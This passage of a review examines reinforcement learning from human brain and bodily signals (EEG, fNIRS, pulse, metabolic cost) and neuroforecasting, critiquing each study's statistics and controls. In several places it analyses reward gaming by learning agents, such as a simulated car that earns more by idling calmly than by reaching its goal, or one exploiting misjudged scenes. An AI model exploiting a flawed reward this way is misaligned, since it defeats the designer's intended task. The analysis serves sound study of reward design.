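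Taken literally, this means that the EEG reward did not depend on what the arm did. Each person had provided about 500 responses to the robot, and the decoder did not change during training, so the rewards would be a repeating sequence of about 500 fixed numbers. At one number per step, the sequence would repeat about 300 times in 150,000 steps. A lurch towards the cereal box would earn 0.8 if it coincided with the response to a correct head turn, and a clean grasp would earn 0.2 if it coincided with the response to a wrong one. On average, every move would earn the same. The arm also could not increase its total reward by prolonging an episode, as it can with some reward offsets, because every episode in the July experiment lasted 1,000 steps.

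Success could still have improved for other reasons. An untrained arm is likely to hit obstacles many times before it first delivers the can, so with the sparse reward it may learn to keep still. Random rewards might keep it moving by temporarily making some positions look better than others, in which case they would work as well as rewards from brain signals.

The other possibility is that the software used a matching rule that the papers do not describe. For example, it could have replayed a response to a wrong head turn whenever the arm strayed too far from the ideal path, and a response to a correct one otherwise. Suppose p averages 0.7 for responses to wrong turns and 0.3 for responses to correct ones. Moves that kept the arm close enough to the path would then earn 0.7 on average, and the others 0.3. The arm would be learning from a weaker and noisier version of the programmer's rule,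 so a success rate between those of the sparse and dense rewards would be unsurprising. Such an experiment could measure how much decoding error the learning algorithm tolerates, but the judgment of each move would come from the rule.

A control run with shuffled signals would help to distinguish these explanations. The software would decode the same recordings but assign the results to the arm's moves at random. Success should fall if a rule had originally matched the recordings to the moves, but stay about the same if they were simply streamed in order. If there was a rule, a second run could use it directly as the reward, without EEG. The two papers and the thesis report neither run.

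The results for individual participants are mixed evidence on whether the method depends on the information in the EEG. Kim, Shin and Lee found that EEG helped even when the decoder was barely better than chance, which they take as a sign of robustness. In the live experiments by Akinola and colleagues and by Wang, Shi and colleagues, however, decoders at 57 per cent accuracy or below were too weak for the robot to learn from. The benefit from near-chance decoders may therefore mean that the method does not depend on the information in the EEG. Kim, Shin and Lee also report that more accurate decoders generally gave better results, which is evidence against the idea that a random reward would have worked as well. It does not rule that out, because an accurate decoder also tends to produce probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so even a random sequence of its outputs would vary more.

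### Two papers with different best weights

The follow-up used the same kind of arm and obstacle task but trained for 250,000 steps. It changed the EEG reward to 0.5 − p, multiplied it by a weight and added it to the sparse reward. A weight of zero in the table means the arm learned from the sparse reward alone.

| Weight | Success rate | Standard deviation | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
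| 0 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.86 |

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* explains the decline above 0.3 by arguing that a large weight amplifies the noise in the EEG signal until it interferes with the task. That is plausible, but amplified noise would interfere whether or not the signal also contained useful information. In the July paper, the largest of three weights, 0.7, worked best and the smallest, 0.1, helped least. The follow-up does not discuss this difference.

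Part of it may come from the longer training, which sometimes let the arm learn the task from the sparse reward alone, leaving less for EEG to add. The new formula is a less likely cause, because a constant offset makes no difference when all episodes are equally long.

Chance may also explain some of the difference between the averages of 0.22 and 0.37. Their reported standard deviations, 0.38 and 0.45, are close to the 0.41 and 0.48 expected if every test of the arm had ended in complete success or complete failure, so most tests were probably nearly all-or-nothing. With this much variation, each reward would need about 60 independent runs for the difference to be twice its standard error. The follow-up ran the best weight five times with each of the 12 people's recordings, for a total of 60 runs, but it does not report how many runs are behind each row of the table.

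These figures give little support to the paper's claim that small and moderate weights reduced collisions. Average collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and fell only slightly at 0.3, with standard deviations between 9 and 16. The average was lowest at 0.5, where the arm also succeeded least often. The paper suggests that strong feedback made the arm cautious.

### Recordings that stay with their moves

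In their 2026 robot study, Santaniello and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training the robot on the same moves that people had seen or made. They used the NEURO-LOOP dataset's fNIRS recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered the simulated arm. For every moment, the dataset stores the arm's state, its action, the task reward and the person's signal.

The learning algorithm can use moves made by someone else. It stores past moves and replays them to a neural network that estimates action values. It replays high-priority moves more often, and a move's priority normally depends on the size of its temporal-difference error. Santaniello and colleagues added the recorded moves to training and used the decoded fNIRS signal to change the moves' rewards, priorities or action values. Once the recordings ran out, the robot continued to practise without brain signals.

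For the decoders that sort moves into classes, the formula is

n = (x + c × μ[ŷ]) × β

Here x is the number to be changed, ŷ is the class the decoder assigned (such as good or bad), and c is its confidence. The term μ[ŷ] is the expected value of x for moves of that class, and β scales the result. Suppose a move has an action value of 2, good moves have an average value of 3, bad moves have an average value of 1, and β = 1. If the decoder is 70 per cent confident that the move was good, the new value is 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. If it is equally confident that the move was bad, the new value is 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.7. Both labels raise the value in this example, but "good" raises it by 1.4 more.

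Changing the action values improved learning most, and combining all three changes did about as well. Changing only the priorities gave a small improvement, and changing only the reward made little or no difference. The comparison robot learned from the same recorded moves without the brain signal. This control is important because about half the moves in the watching task were near-optimal, so the robot could have learned something from them alone. But each curve averages only five runs, and the main comparison uses the best value of β, a setting the comparison robot did not have.

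Santaniello and colleagues suggest that action values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. Their use of hindsight experience replay may also have contributed. This technique treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to put the cube wherever it ended up, and normally recalculates the rewards for this new goal, which could erase a change based on the brain signal. Santaniello and colleagues describe their result for the reward as consistent with that of Kim, Shin and Lee, who found that EEG feedback performed similarly to a dense reward. However, EEG feedback also performed much better than the sparse reward in that experiment, while adding fNIRS to the reward produced no such gain.

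The signal helped most when the robot learned from the recordings at the very start of training. It still helped somewhat if the recordings were introduced once the robot was succeeding in 20 per cent of its attempts, but gave no benefit after that. This makes brain signals a possible way to start learning.

To check that the gains came from the brain signal, Santaniello and colleagues added noise to the decoder's output. With two classes, a noise level of 0.5 reverses each label with probability 0.5. As the noise increased, the gains from changing action values shrank and performance approached that of the comparison robot, while the results for the reward hardly changed. They conclude that the brain signal caused the improvement.

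Part of the gain may have come from the formula itself, which changes the values of all the recorded moves whatever their labels. At a noise level of 0.5, the two-class decoder's labels are reversed half the time, which makes them random, so they should have given no advantage. But Santaniello and colleagues report that in the watching task the decoder's performance fell only to the level of the three-class decoder, which still did better than the comparison robot in most conditions. A run with β unchanged and the labels shuffled between moves would measure how much of the gain came from the formula.

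A further doubt is that the decoder was probably trained on many of the recordings, with their correct labels, that it later decoded for the robot. Santaniello and colleagues trained it on "all available participant data", and the robot then learned from the dataset until it had used all of it. If the decoder had memorised some of these labels, that part of the robot's feedback would have come from the near-optimal policies used to produce them, not from brain signals. The noise test would not reveal this, because noise corrupts a memorised label as much as one read from the brain.

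In earlier tests by Santaniello and colleagues, two-class decoders for the robot tasks were barely better than chance on new people. Repeating the robot experiment with a decoder trained without the person's data would show how much of the gain remains. Santaniello and colleagues also leave a comparison of fNIRS with other kinds of human feedback to future work.

### Predicting the response from the scene

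A model that predicts the brain's response can score scenes no one has seen, so researchers don't have to match recordings to the agent's moves. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for a simulated car. Other researchers have done something similar with a driver's pulse.

The analysis covered 20 of the 32 people recruited, leaving out those who felt motion sick or did not engage enough with the task. Drivers wore a virtual reality headset and an EEG cap and followed a car that sometimes braked without warning, while believing that another car was close behind them. The sudden braking produced a P300, a positive wave that grows with surprise, and it was larger when the driver had to brake than when software controlled the pedals. The wave is a reaction to a hazard and not to a mistake, so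 a driver who brakes perfectly can still have a large one.

Zhuang and colleagues split the responses at 1.7 microvolts into two equal groups, strong and weak, and trained a small neural network to predict the group from images of the road. Its accuracy averaged 82 per cent over five rounds of cross-validation. This is surprisingly high, because much of the variation in single brain responses comes from background activity, which images of the road should not predict. If the amplitudes follow a normal distribution, 82 per cent accuracy means that the scene explains about 70 per cent of their variation. Cleaning the EEG may have removed much of the background activity. If the training and test data included the same drivers, the network could also have identified drivers by how closely they followed the car in front, and learned whose responses were usually large.

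At every training step, the car lost points equal to the predicted probability of a strong response. It could reduce this penalty by avoiding situations that would startle a driver, for example by staying further back. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one for standing still, and earned points for keeping a suitable gap. The network was trained on moments when the car in front braked, but the reward used its predictions throughout the drive. A car that trains for a million steps may also find scenes that the network wrongly scores as calm.

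Zhuang and colleagues trained five models with each method and tested them in a town they had not trained in. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions. The table gives the average and the spread.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Task reward with a limit on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
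| Examples of human driving added to the car's experience | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward learned from people's choices between video clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

If the spreads are standard deviations over the five models, the 63-point advantage over the task reward in emergency braking is nearly four times its standard error. The 13-point advantage over people's choices between clips has a standard error of 22, so five models are too few to show which method is better. The 12-point difference between the predicted response and the task reward in the left turn has a standard error of 10 and is also inconclusive.

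It is also unclear what the network predicted in the left-turn task, where the danger is oncoming traffic. Zhuang and colleagues defined the brain response by the braking of a car in front, and they do not name an equivalent event at the junction. They acknowledge that each prediction model works only for its own kind of scenario.

The brain method saved little human time. Three people spent about ten hours in total on 2,000 comparisons between clips. For emergency braking, 20 people each drove four sessions of about six minutes, for a total of eight hours, not counting the time spent fitting EEG caps or the people whose data the researchers excluded. The drivers did not have to judge anything, but a P300 does not directly record which driving a person prefers, as the clip comparisons did.

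Zhuang and colleagues did not compare their method with a hazard detector that uses no brain data. A network given road images could predict strong brain responses by detecting whether the car in front is close, and a programmer could penalise closeness directly. They already used the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in the simulator to calculate the time to a collision, which their driving network learned to estimate. However, they did not test a penalty based on this time, or a prediction network trained on shuffled brain responses. The method that limited collisions is not an adequate substitute because it counts only actual collisions, whereas the predicted brain response can penalise a dangerous approach before a crash.

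## Skin conductance, pulse and metabolic cost as rewards

Zhuang and colleagues' simulated car learned from predicted brain responses, eight years after another simulated car had learned from a predicted pulse. Signals from the rest of the body are easier to record than EEG because a finger clip, wristband or chest strap replaces the electrode cap, but they arrive later and have more possible causes. They have worked best as rewards when the designer wants to improve the bodily state itself.

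### What each signal reflects

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, blood vessels and glands without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch dominates at rest. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* explains that the two branches can change independently, so researchers can't infer the activity of one from that of the other.

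To record skin conductance, researchers apply about half a volt between two electrodes, usually on the palm. Only sympathetic nerves reach the sweat glands there, according to *Autonomic Nervous System Responses During Perception of Masked Speech*, so skin conductance reflects only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system. The heart is affected by both the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches, and the parasympathetic branch can slow it. In *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, more arousing material raised volunteers' skin conductance while their heart rate fell. The common measures of heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, mostly reflect the parasympathetic branch.

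Arousal shrinks the pulse more at the fingertip than at the forehead or the ear, according to *From classic to cutting-edge*, a 2026 review of sleep monitoring.

Oxygen use reflects physical effort more directly. A mask measures the oxygen a person takes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Software converts these measurements into metabolic cost, the energy the body uses per second, in watts per kilogram of body mass.

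### Which action gets the credit

Skin conductance typically starts to change 1 to 5 seconds after a stimulus. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement* measured this delay when a grey screen changed to a video, and found averages of 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0 seconds for three videos. The peak comes later. *Not seeing or feeling is still believing* reported an experiment with painful heat in which skin conductance peaked between 4.5 and 5.3 seconds after the cue.

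If a robot that moves once a second swings its arm towards a glass, the observer's skin conductance might start to rise three seconds later and peak after five. Software that penalises whatever the robot is doing when the signal rises would then penalise the wrong moves.

| Seconds after the bad move began | Robot's move | Skin conductance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swings towards the glass | Unchanged | None |
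| 1 | Stops | Unchanged | None |
| 2 | Backs away | Unchanged | None |
| 3 | Takes a wider route | Starts to rise | Small |
| 4 | Reaches the table | Rising | Larger |
| 5 | Puts the cup down safely | Peaks | Largest |

The software could instead assign each response to the move made three seconds earlier, but for two of the three videos that delay would have been wrong by about a second, or one move. It could also divide the penalty equally among all the moves made 1 to 5 seconds earlier. The bad move would then get only a fifth of the penalty, and the robot would have to repeat it many times, with different moves around it, to identify it.

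Heart rate responds to exertion much more slowly. Manzoori, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive hip exoskeleton control using heart rate feedback reduces oxygen cost*, measured it as people went from walking to climbing stairs. Heart rate took about 44 seconds to make 63 per cent of its total change, a period called the time constant. If the change follows an exponential curve, only 20 per cent of it has happened after 10 seconds and 93 per cent after two minutes. Yet in some people heart rate began to rise up to 20 seconds before the climb, because they knew it was coming. Shifting the recording by a fixed delay can't correct for both the slow response and the early rise.

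### Alarm, effort or delight

Even with the timing solved, a designer has to decide whether a rise in heart rate or skin conductance should count as a reward or a penalty. In *Multilevel analysis of facial expressions of emotion and script*, heart rate was higher for happiness, anger, fear and surprise than for sadness, disgust or neutral material. A robot penalised for raising heart rate would avoid both frightening people and making them happy. Skin conductance distinguished happiness somewhat better, since it rose more for anger, fear and surprise, but surprise can be pleasant.

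Meta-analyses are not much more encouraging. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cites one by Cacioppo and colleagues in which some measures, such as blood pressure, gave some indication of whether an emotion was pleasant. It also cites one by Behnke and colleagues in which positive emotions produced either no increase in autonomic activity or weak, highly variable increases that did not distinguish one positive emotion from another. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues did not confirm that emotions such as disgust, sadness and fear each have their own bodily pattern, but the paper still lists heart rate among the measures that depend on whether an emotion is positive or negative.

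If Behnke and colleagues are right, a strong rise is more likely to mean distress than delight, so it can be used as a penalty. But a robot that pleased its observer would then earn about the same reward as one that did nothing.

Skin conductance also rises after any sufficiently large or novel change in the surroundings, so surprise is a problem for it, as it is for brain signals. *Affective Agent* (2026) points out that a wearable device can't determine from a raised heart rate alone whether its user is exercising, worrying about a deadline or drinking coffee.

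More sensors and longer recordings may help. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes a 2025 study that classified positive and negative states from five days of wrist recordings of heart rate, skin conductance and movement. It also cites a 2023 review that described moving from the laboratory to everyday life as still the field's central open problem. Many everyday devices don't measure skin conductance, so *PULSE* (2025) uses it only while training its stress detector, which then runs on cheaper sensors.

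### A car that learned from a predicted pulse

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, tested whether drivers' pulses could help a simulated car learn. Four licensed drivers, two men and two women, each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a virtual maze of walls and ramps. A sensor on the index finger recorded their pulse, and software rescaled the height of its peaks to between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning higher arousal. In one recording, the peaks began to shrink before the driver hit a wall, so they gave an early warning that a penalty for collisions can't give.

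McDuff and Kapoor then trained an eight-layer neural network to predict the pulse height from greyscale images of the driver's view, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. They used the first three-quarters of each recording for training and the rest for testing, about 102,000 images in all. The root-mean-square error was 0.115 for all four drivers together, 0.21 lower than for random guesses, and between 0.10 and 0.19 for individual drivers.

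Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, and it is uncertain whether the network would beat a harder one. The car learned from the first driver's model, which had an error of 0.189, compared with 0.339 for random guesses. McDuff and Kapoor do not describe how they made the guesses. If they drew them evenly from 0 to 1, always predicting the average pulse height of the test images would have given an error of at most 0.18, slightly better than the network's. If they shuffled real pulse heights instead, the same method would have given an error of 0.24, and the network was clearly better. They do, however, report similar results with the other drivers' models, some of which had much lower errors.

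The car received a weighted sum of two rewards:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse height

The task was to drive fast, to get far from the start, or to reach a goal worth 10 points. A collision subtracted 10 points and ended the episode. McDuff and Kapoor trained the car with Q-learning, using a neural network instead of a table of action values, and averaged ten runs for each value of λ.

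The car trained on the network's predictions of a driver's pulse instead of a live person's reactions, so the reward for each view came immediately. But the recordings behind those predictions contained the body's delay. McDuff and Kapoor matched images to pulse readings by time and describe no correction for how long the blood vessels take to narrow, so the network may have partly learned what the road looks like just after a danger.

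Intermediate weights worked best. With λ around 0.25, the car improved at all three tasks faster than with the task reward alone. With low values of λ, it stayed safe by hardly moving, because waiting could earn more than reaching the goal. At λ = 0.1, reaching the goal adds 1 point, while a calm view with a predicted pulse height of 0.9 adds 0.81 points at every step. Two steps in a quiet corner earn more than the goal, unless the car discounts later rewards very steeply. At λ = 0.25, waiting takes four steps to earn more than the goal, so the incentive to wait is weaker but remains.

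This also complicates the evidence on safety. McDuff and Kapoor conclude that the pulse reward reduced collisions during learning, but they plot episode lengths. An episode ended when the car crashed, so longer episodes mean fewer crashes per minute of driving, but a nearly stationary car also has long episodes. In the distance task, episodes did not grow longer during training, which McDuff and Kapoor attribute to the car driving further and faster. The better evidence is that, at intermediate weights, the car scored higher on the tasks and also went longer without crashing.

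In another test, they set λ to 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of the episode. The pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode, half in the second and 5 per cent in the twentieth. In the speed task, the car went much longer between crashes with this schedule than with a constant λ of 0.25. The car learned caution from the pulse reward first and then trained mostly on the task reward. Xu and colleagues faded out their brain signal in a similar way.

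The network might only have been measuring how close the walls were. To check, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its output with 1 − e^(−distance to the wall), and the car did worse. They suggest that the network also captured other risks, such as turning at high speed. But if it received one still image at a time, as their description implies, it had no direct measure of speed. The formula was also a weak baseline. If the distance is in metres, the formula's value already reaches 0.95 three metres from a wall and hardly changes beyond that. They did not try other scales, or a control network trained on shuffled pulse readings.

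### Keeping a person at a chosen level

In the 2000s, Changchun Liu, Pramila Rani, Nilanjan Sarkar and colleagues built a robotic basketball coach that estimated a player's anxiety from bodily signals and changed the game's settings in response. They found that 79 per cent of players were less anxious when the game adapted to their anxiety than when it adapted only to how well they played.

The coach aimed to keep anxiety at a desired level while the player's skill improved. Aiming for a set level is a better use of an arousal signal than minimising arousal, because a game that is too easy is also a failure. The signal's delay also matters less if each setting lasts long enough for the body to respond. The signal is still ambiguous, because a harder game may raise arousal through effort as well as anxiety.

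*PulseRide* (2025) uses heart rate in a similar way to control exertion in a robotic wheelchair. A first phase of 2 minutes and 15 seconds establishes the rider's normal range of heart rate and speed, and sets personal boundaries between moderate, transitional and extreme intensity. The reward depends on these boundaries, and the chair then learns for 20 minutes with the rider in it. Heart rate is a reasonable measure because the chair is meant to regulate physical effort. But if a rider's heart responds as slowly as the stair climbers' did, 20 minutes is only about 27 time constants, so the chair can learn from at most a few dozen settled readings.

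Heating and cooling also change slowly, which makes them well suited to bodily feedback. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) modelled each participant's comfort from heart rate, skin temperature and room conditions. Three learning controllers then chose temperature changes to maximise predicted comfort, with a penalty for unnecessary or unstable changes. As with the car, the controllers learned in simulation. Their comfort scores were also predictions, so the experiment compares how well the controllers raised predicted comfort and does not establish that people would feel more comfortable.

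### Minimising the energy cost of walking

An exoskeleton is a frame worn on the body, often with motors that help to move the joints. One of its purposes is to make walking less tiring, so its designers can measure the energy a person uses and tune the device to reduce it. In 2017, Juanjuan Zhang, Steven Collins and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this with 11 people who wore a device on one ankle. The best pattern for each person reduced metabolic cost by an average of 24 per cent compared with wearing the device without any assistance. Kulick (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology*, calls the method human-in-the-loop optimization. It repeats four steps:

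1. The software proposes several patterns of ankle assistance, scattered around its current best guess.
2. The person walks with each pattern for two minutes while a mask measures their breathing.
3. The software estimates the metabolic cost at which each pattern would settle.
4. It ranks the patterns, moves its best guess towards the cheapest ones, adjusts how widely it will scatter the next set, and starts again.

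The third step deals with the body's delay. If the cost was c₀ under the previous pattern and will settle at C under the new one, the reading after t seconds is roughly

c(t) = C + (c₀ − C)e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant, which for metabolic cost is close to the 44 seconds measured for heart rate. Suppose the cost is falling from 4.0 to 3.0 watts per kilogram. The reading is 3.37 after 44 seconds and 3.07 after two minutes, and the software fits the curve to the readings to find where it will end. It can do this only because the pattern stays the same throughout. A robot that changed its action every second would give the software no such curve.

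Even so, metabolic cost is slow to measure, and the measurements are noisy (Kim, 2017, *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*). *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking* (Ding, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2017 ankle experiment took 83 minutes on average to optimize four settings. Optimizing the 2018 study's textile suit, which assists the hip, took 21 minutes, though the suit had only two settings. The software estimated the metabolic cost of every combination of settings, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, and next tried the combination with the largest expected improvement. Eight people used 17.4 per cent less energy on average than when walking without the suit, with individual savings of 7 to 34 per cent. Most of the best settings were at the edge of the permitted range, so a wider range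 might have saved more.

Later work extended the method to more joints. In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, four people walked with assistance at all three joints of each leg, which halved metabolic cost. *Real-Time Estimation of User Adaptation During Hip Exosuit-Assisted Walking*, a 2026 article, puts typical savings from optimized assistance at 5 to 20 per cent and stresses that people must learn to use it. This complicates the search, because a pattern tried late in a session may seem to take less energy only because the wearer has had more practice. Ding and colleagues recruited people who had worn the suit before, and suggest that software could discard old measurements as the wearer adapts.

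### Taking the laboratory away

A breathing mask is impractical in daily life. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a model that uses ankle movement to predict which of two assistance patterns will make walking take less energy. They trained the model on earlier laboratory recordings of people walking under about 3,600 conditions. In the laboratory, the model-based method found settings as good as those found with the mask in 32 minutes, a quarter of the time. Ten people then walked outdoors for an hour while the exoskeleton adjusted its settings. Afterwards, they used 17 per cent less energy per distance and walked 9 per cent faster than in normal shoes. Slade and colleagues measured the energy savings with breathing equipment, independently of the model that had guided the search.

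Manzoori and colleagues measured heart rate with a chest strap instead. Their hip exoskeleton followed a fixed rule rather than learning from heart rate. It increased its assistance in proportion to how far the wearer's heart rate had risen from its usual minimum towards its usual maximum. If someone's range is 80 to 160 beats a minute, a rate of 120 gives half of the available increase. Twelve people walked a 10-minute route with slopes and stairs. On the long final incline, they used 11.8 per cent less oxygen than without the device. On a flight of stairs that took about 15 seconds, the assistance adapted too late to produce a significant saving, and after climbs it stayed too high. The experiment didn't test constant assistance, so it can't show how much of the saving came from the heart-rate rule. Manzoori and colleagues also warn that emotional arousal can raise heart rate, so a nervous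 wearer could get stronger assistance without needing it.

Wearers can also tune the device themselves. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, gave 11 people a remote control with four settings for a hip exoskeleton. Participants took 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, and used 16.6 per cent less energy with it than when the motors gave no assistance. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that this is 13 per cent less than participants would use without the exoskeleton. Changing any one of the timings by up to 8 per cent of a stride had no significant effect on energy use, so people probably chose partly for comfort.

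Another 2026 study, *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned an exoskeleton using wearers' preferences and used bodily signals only to evaluate the result. Metabolic cost was 9 to 13 per cent lower than without the exoskeleton in three tasks, but heart rate was only 3 to 9 per cent lower. Bodily measurements may therefore be more useful as a check than as the reward when the wearer can report a preference. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026), subjective feedback is so well established that using it no longer makes a tuning method new.

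### When less of the signal is better

Minimising a bodily signal can go wrong even when the signal measures something the designer cares about. Walkers, for example, would use the least energy by standing still. Zhang, Ding and their colleagues prevented this by having people walk on a treadmill at a set speed, and Slade and colleagues checked speed as well as energy per distance outdoors. McDuff and Kapoor's car had no minimum speed, so if the reward gave too much weight to the pulse, the car could keep its imaginary driver calm by barely moving.

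The reward must also reflect effort across the whole body. *Task-Dependent Effectiveness of a Quasi-Direct-Drive Upper-Limb Exoskeleton*, a 2026 study of overhead work, found that a motorised arm support reduced activity in a shoulder muscle by 68 per cent. Yet the wearers' metabolic cost rose by 57 per cent when they held a position and by 31 per cent when they moved, probably because other muscles had to work harder to carry the 5-kilogram device. An agent rewarded only for relaxing the shoulder would have been rewarded for using the device, even though it made the work more tiring overall.

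## Forecasting choices and markets from brain activity

Metabolic cost is a good reward for an exoskeleton because it measures what the device is meant to reduce. To test whether a brain signal measures value as directly, researchers must compare it with something other than the experimenter's own labels. In neuroforecasting, they use sales, donations and viewing figures. They scan a few dozen people listening to songs or looking at products, average the brain responses to each item, and test whether the averages forecast these outcomes.

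Forecasting a market from brain activity is a different task from predicting what the person in the scanner will do. *Interactions Between the Nucleus Accumbens and Auditory Cortices Predict Music Reward Value* (Salimpoor, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2013) predicted how much new music was worth to the listener being scanned. *Neural Activity During Health Messaging Predicts Reductions in Smoking* (Falk, Berkman and colleagues, 2011) used smokers' brain responses to advertisements to predict how much the same smokers would cut down. A robot that serves one person needs individual predictions like these, but neuroforecasting studies are better known for their results on markets.

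### Three regions and a theory of shared feelings

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Like fNIRS, it measures changes in blood oxygen, but it covers the whole brain, including deep structures. Researchers mainly look at three regions. The nucleus accumbens, deep in the brain, becomes active when people anticipate a gain. The anterior insula, in a fold at the side of the brain, responds to arousal, uncertainty and threat. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, combines these feelings with considerations such as risk and delay into an overall value.

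Knutson and Genevsky (2018) propose that people's early feelings about a choice are more alike than their later deliberation. Two people may both be drawn to a poster for a film about whales, but one then remembers an unpaid bill and the other a dull documentary. Deliberation makes each person's choices more consistent, but on this theory it also makes them less useful for predicting what other people will choose.

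Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, write the value U of an option to one person as

U = Vₐ + Vᵢ

where Vₐ is the part that people share and Vᵢ is the part peculiar to that person. Suppose that, across a set of options, Vₐ has a standard deviation of 1 and Vᵢ one of 2. One person's values then correlate with the shared part at only 0.45. If personal tastes are independent, averaging over 30 people raises the correlation to 0.94, so the researchers could simply ask them and would hardly need a scanner.

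The theory therefore works best when the volunteers share tastes that the public lacks, because averaging doesn't remove them. If young people at a university share an extra preference with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation for 30 of them falls to 0.68, and recruiting thousands more would raise it only to 0.71. A brain signal that reflected Vₐ alone would avoid this bias.

### Songs and anti-smoking campaigns

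*A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) reused scans from an earlier experiment on how popularity ratings influence adolescents. Twenty-seven participants aged 12 to 17 had each heard 60 short clips from a set of 120 songs by little-known musicians and rated how much they liked them. Berns and Moore later found sales figures for 87 of the songs, covering about three years after the scans.

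Accumbens activity correlated with the logarithm of sales at 0.32, or 0.27 without one unusual song, so it explained at most about a tenth of the variation. Liking correlated with sales at 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the 0.32 and 0.11 correlations would be only 1.4 times its standard error if accumbens activity and liking were unrelated. They were related, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the result is still weak evidence that accumbens activity predicted sales better than liking ratings did.

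Berns and Moore also tried to separate hits from other songs using activity in the accumbens and a second region. They defined a hit as 15,000 copies sold. Their model correctly classified 80 per cent of the non-hits but only 30 per cent of the hits, a balanced accuracy of 55 per cent, and they tested it on the same songs they had used to fit it. The sales figures also included albums, which people may have bought for other songs. The neuroeconomist Antonio Rangel, quoted in Discover's *What makes a song commercially successful*, said he wouldn't invest in a company based on the result.

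Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, compared three television campaigns for an American quit-smoking telephone line. The viewers in the study smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had enrolled in a programme to quit. The researchers measured activity in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that earlier work had linked to changes in behaviour, and asked the viewers which campaign would work best.

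According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Small "Neural Focus Groups" Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*, the increase in calls ranged from 2.8 to 32 times the previous month's level. Campaign C did best, then B, then A. Brain activity gave the same order, while the smokers guessed the reverse. However, with only three campaigns, a random ranking would match the calls one time in six.

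A later test, *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success*, used an email campaign with 400,000 messages. Brain activity and self-report together explained up to 65 per cent of the variation in response, more than self-report alone. The link between brain activity and response held for images that made a strong negative argument against smoking, but not for neutral images of similar composition. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* (Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to banner advertisements in a nationwide campaign.

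### Crowdfunding

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, used the same items to test predictions of individual choices and market outcomes. Thirty people in a scanner looked at 36 documentary film projects from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter and decided whether to fund each one. They had five dollars to spend, and one randomly chosen decision counted for real. When the fundraising ended weeks later, 18 of the 36 projects had been funded. The table shows how often each kind of data classified the outcome correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

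| Data used | The person's own choice | Funding on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (for the market, also choices) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Ratings predicted a person's own choices far better than brain activity did, and adding brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions. People gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choices, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 30 percentage points. Ratings and choices were nearly useless for forecasting the market, while brain activity did somewhat better than chance.

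The whole-brain figure of 67 per cent comes from testing the model on one project at a time, each left out of its training. That is 24 correct forecasts out of 36, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in 30. Success also varied with the type of picture, from 83 per cent for projects illustrated with a face to 50 per cent for text and 17 per cent for places. If each type had 12 projects, a rule that forecast success for faces and failure for places, and guessed for text, would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The comparison favours this rule because it is based on the same outcomes it forecasts. Even so, it raises the possibility that a program could get much of the same information from the pictures. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson report that the brain results did not change when they controlled for the type of picture.

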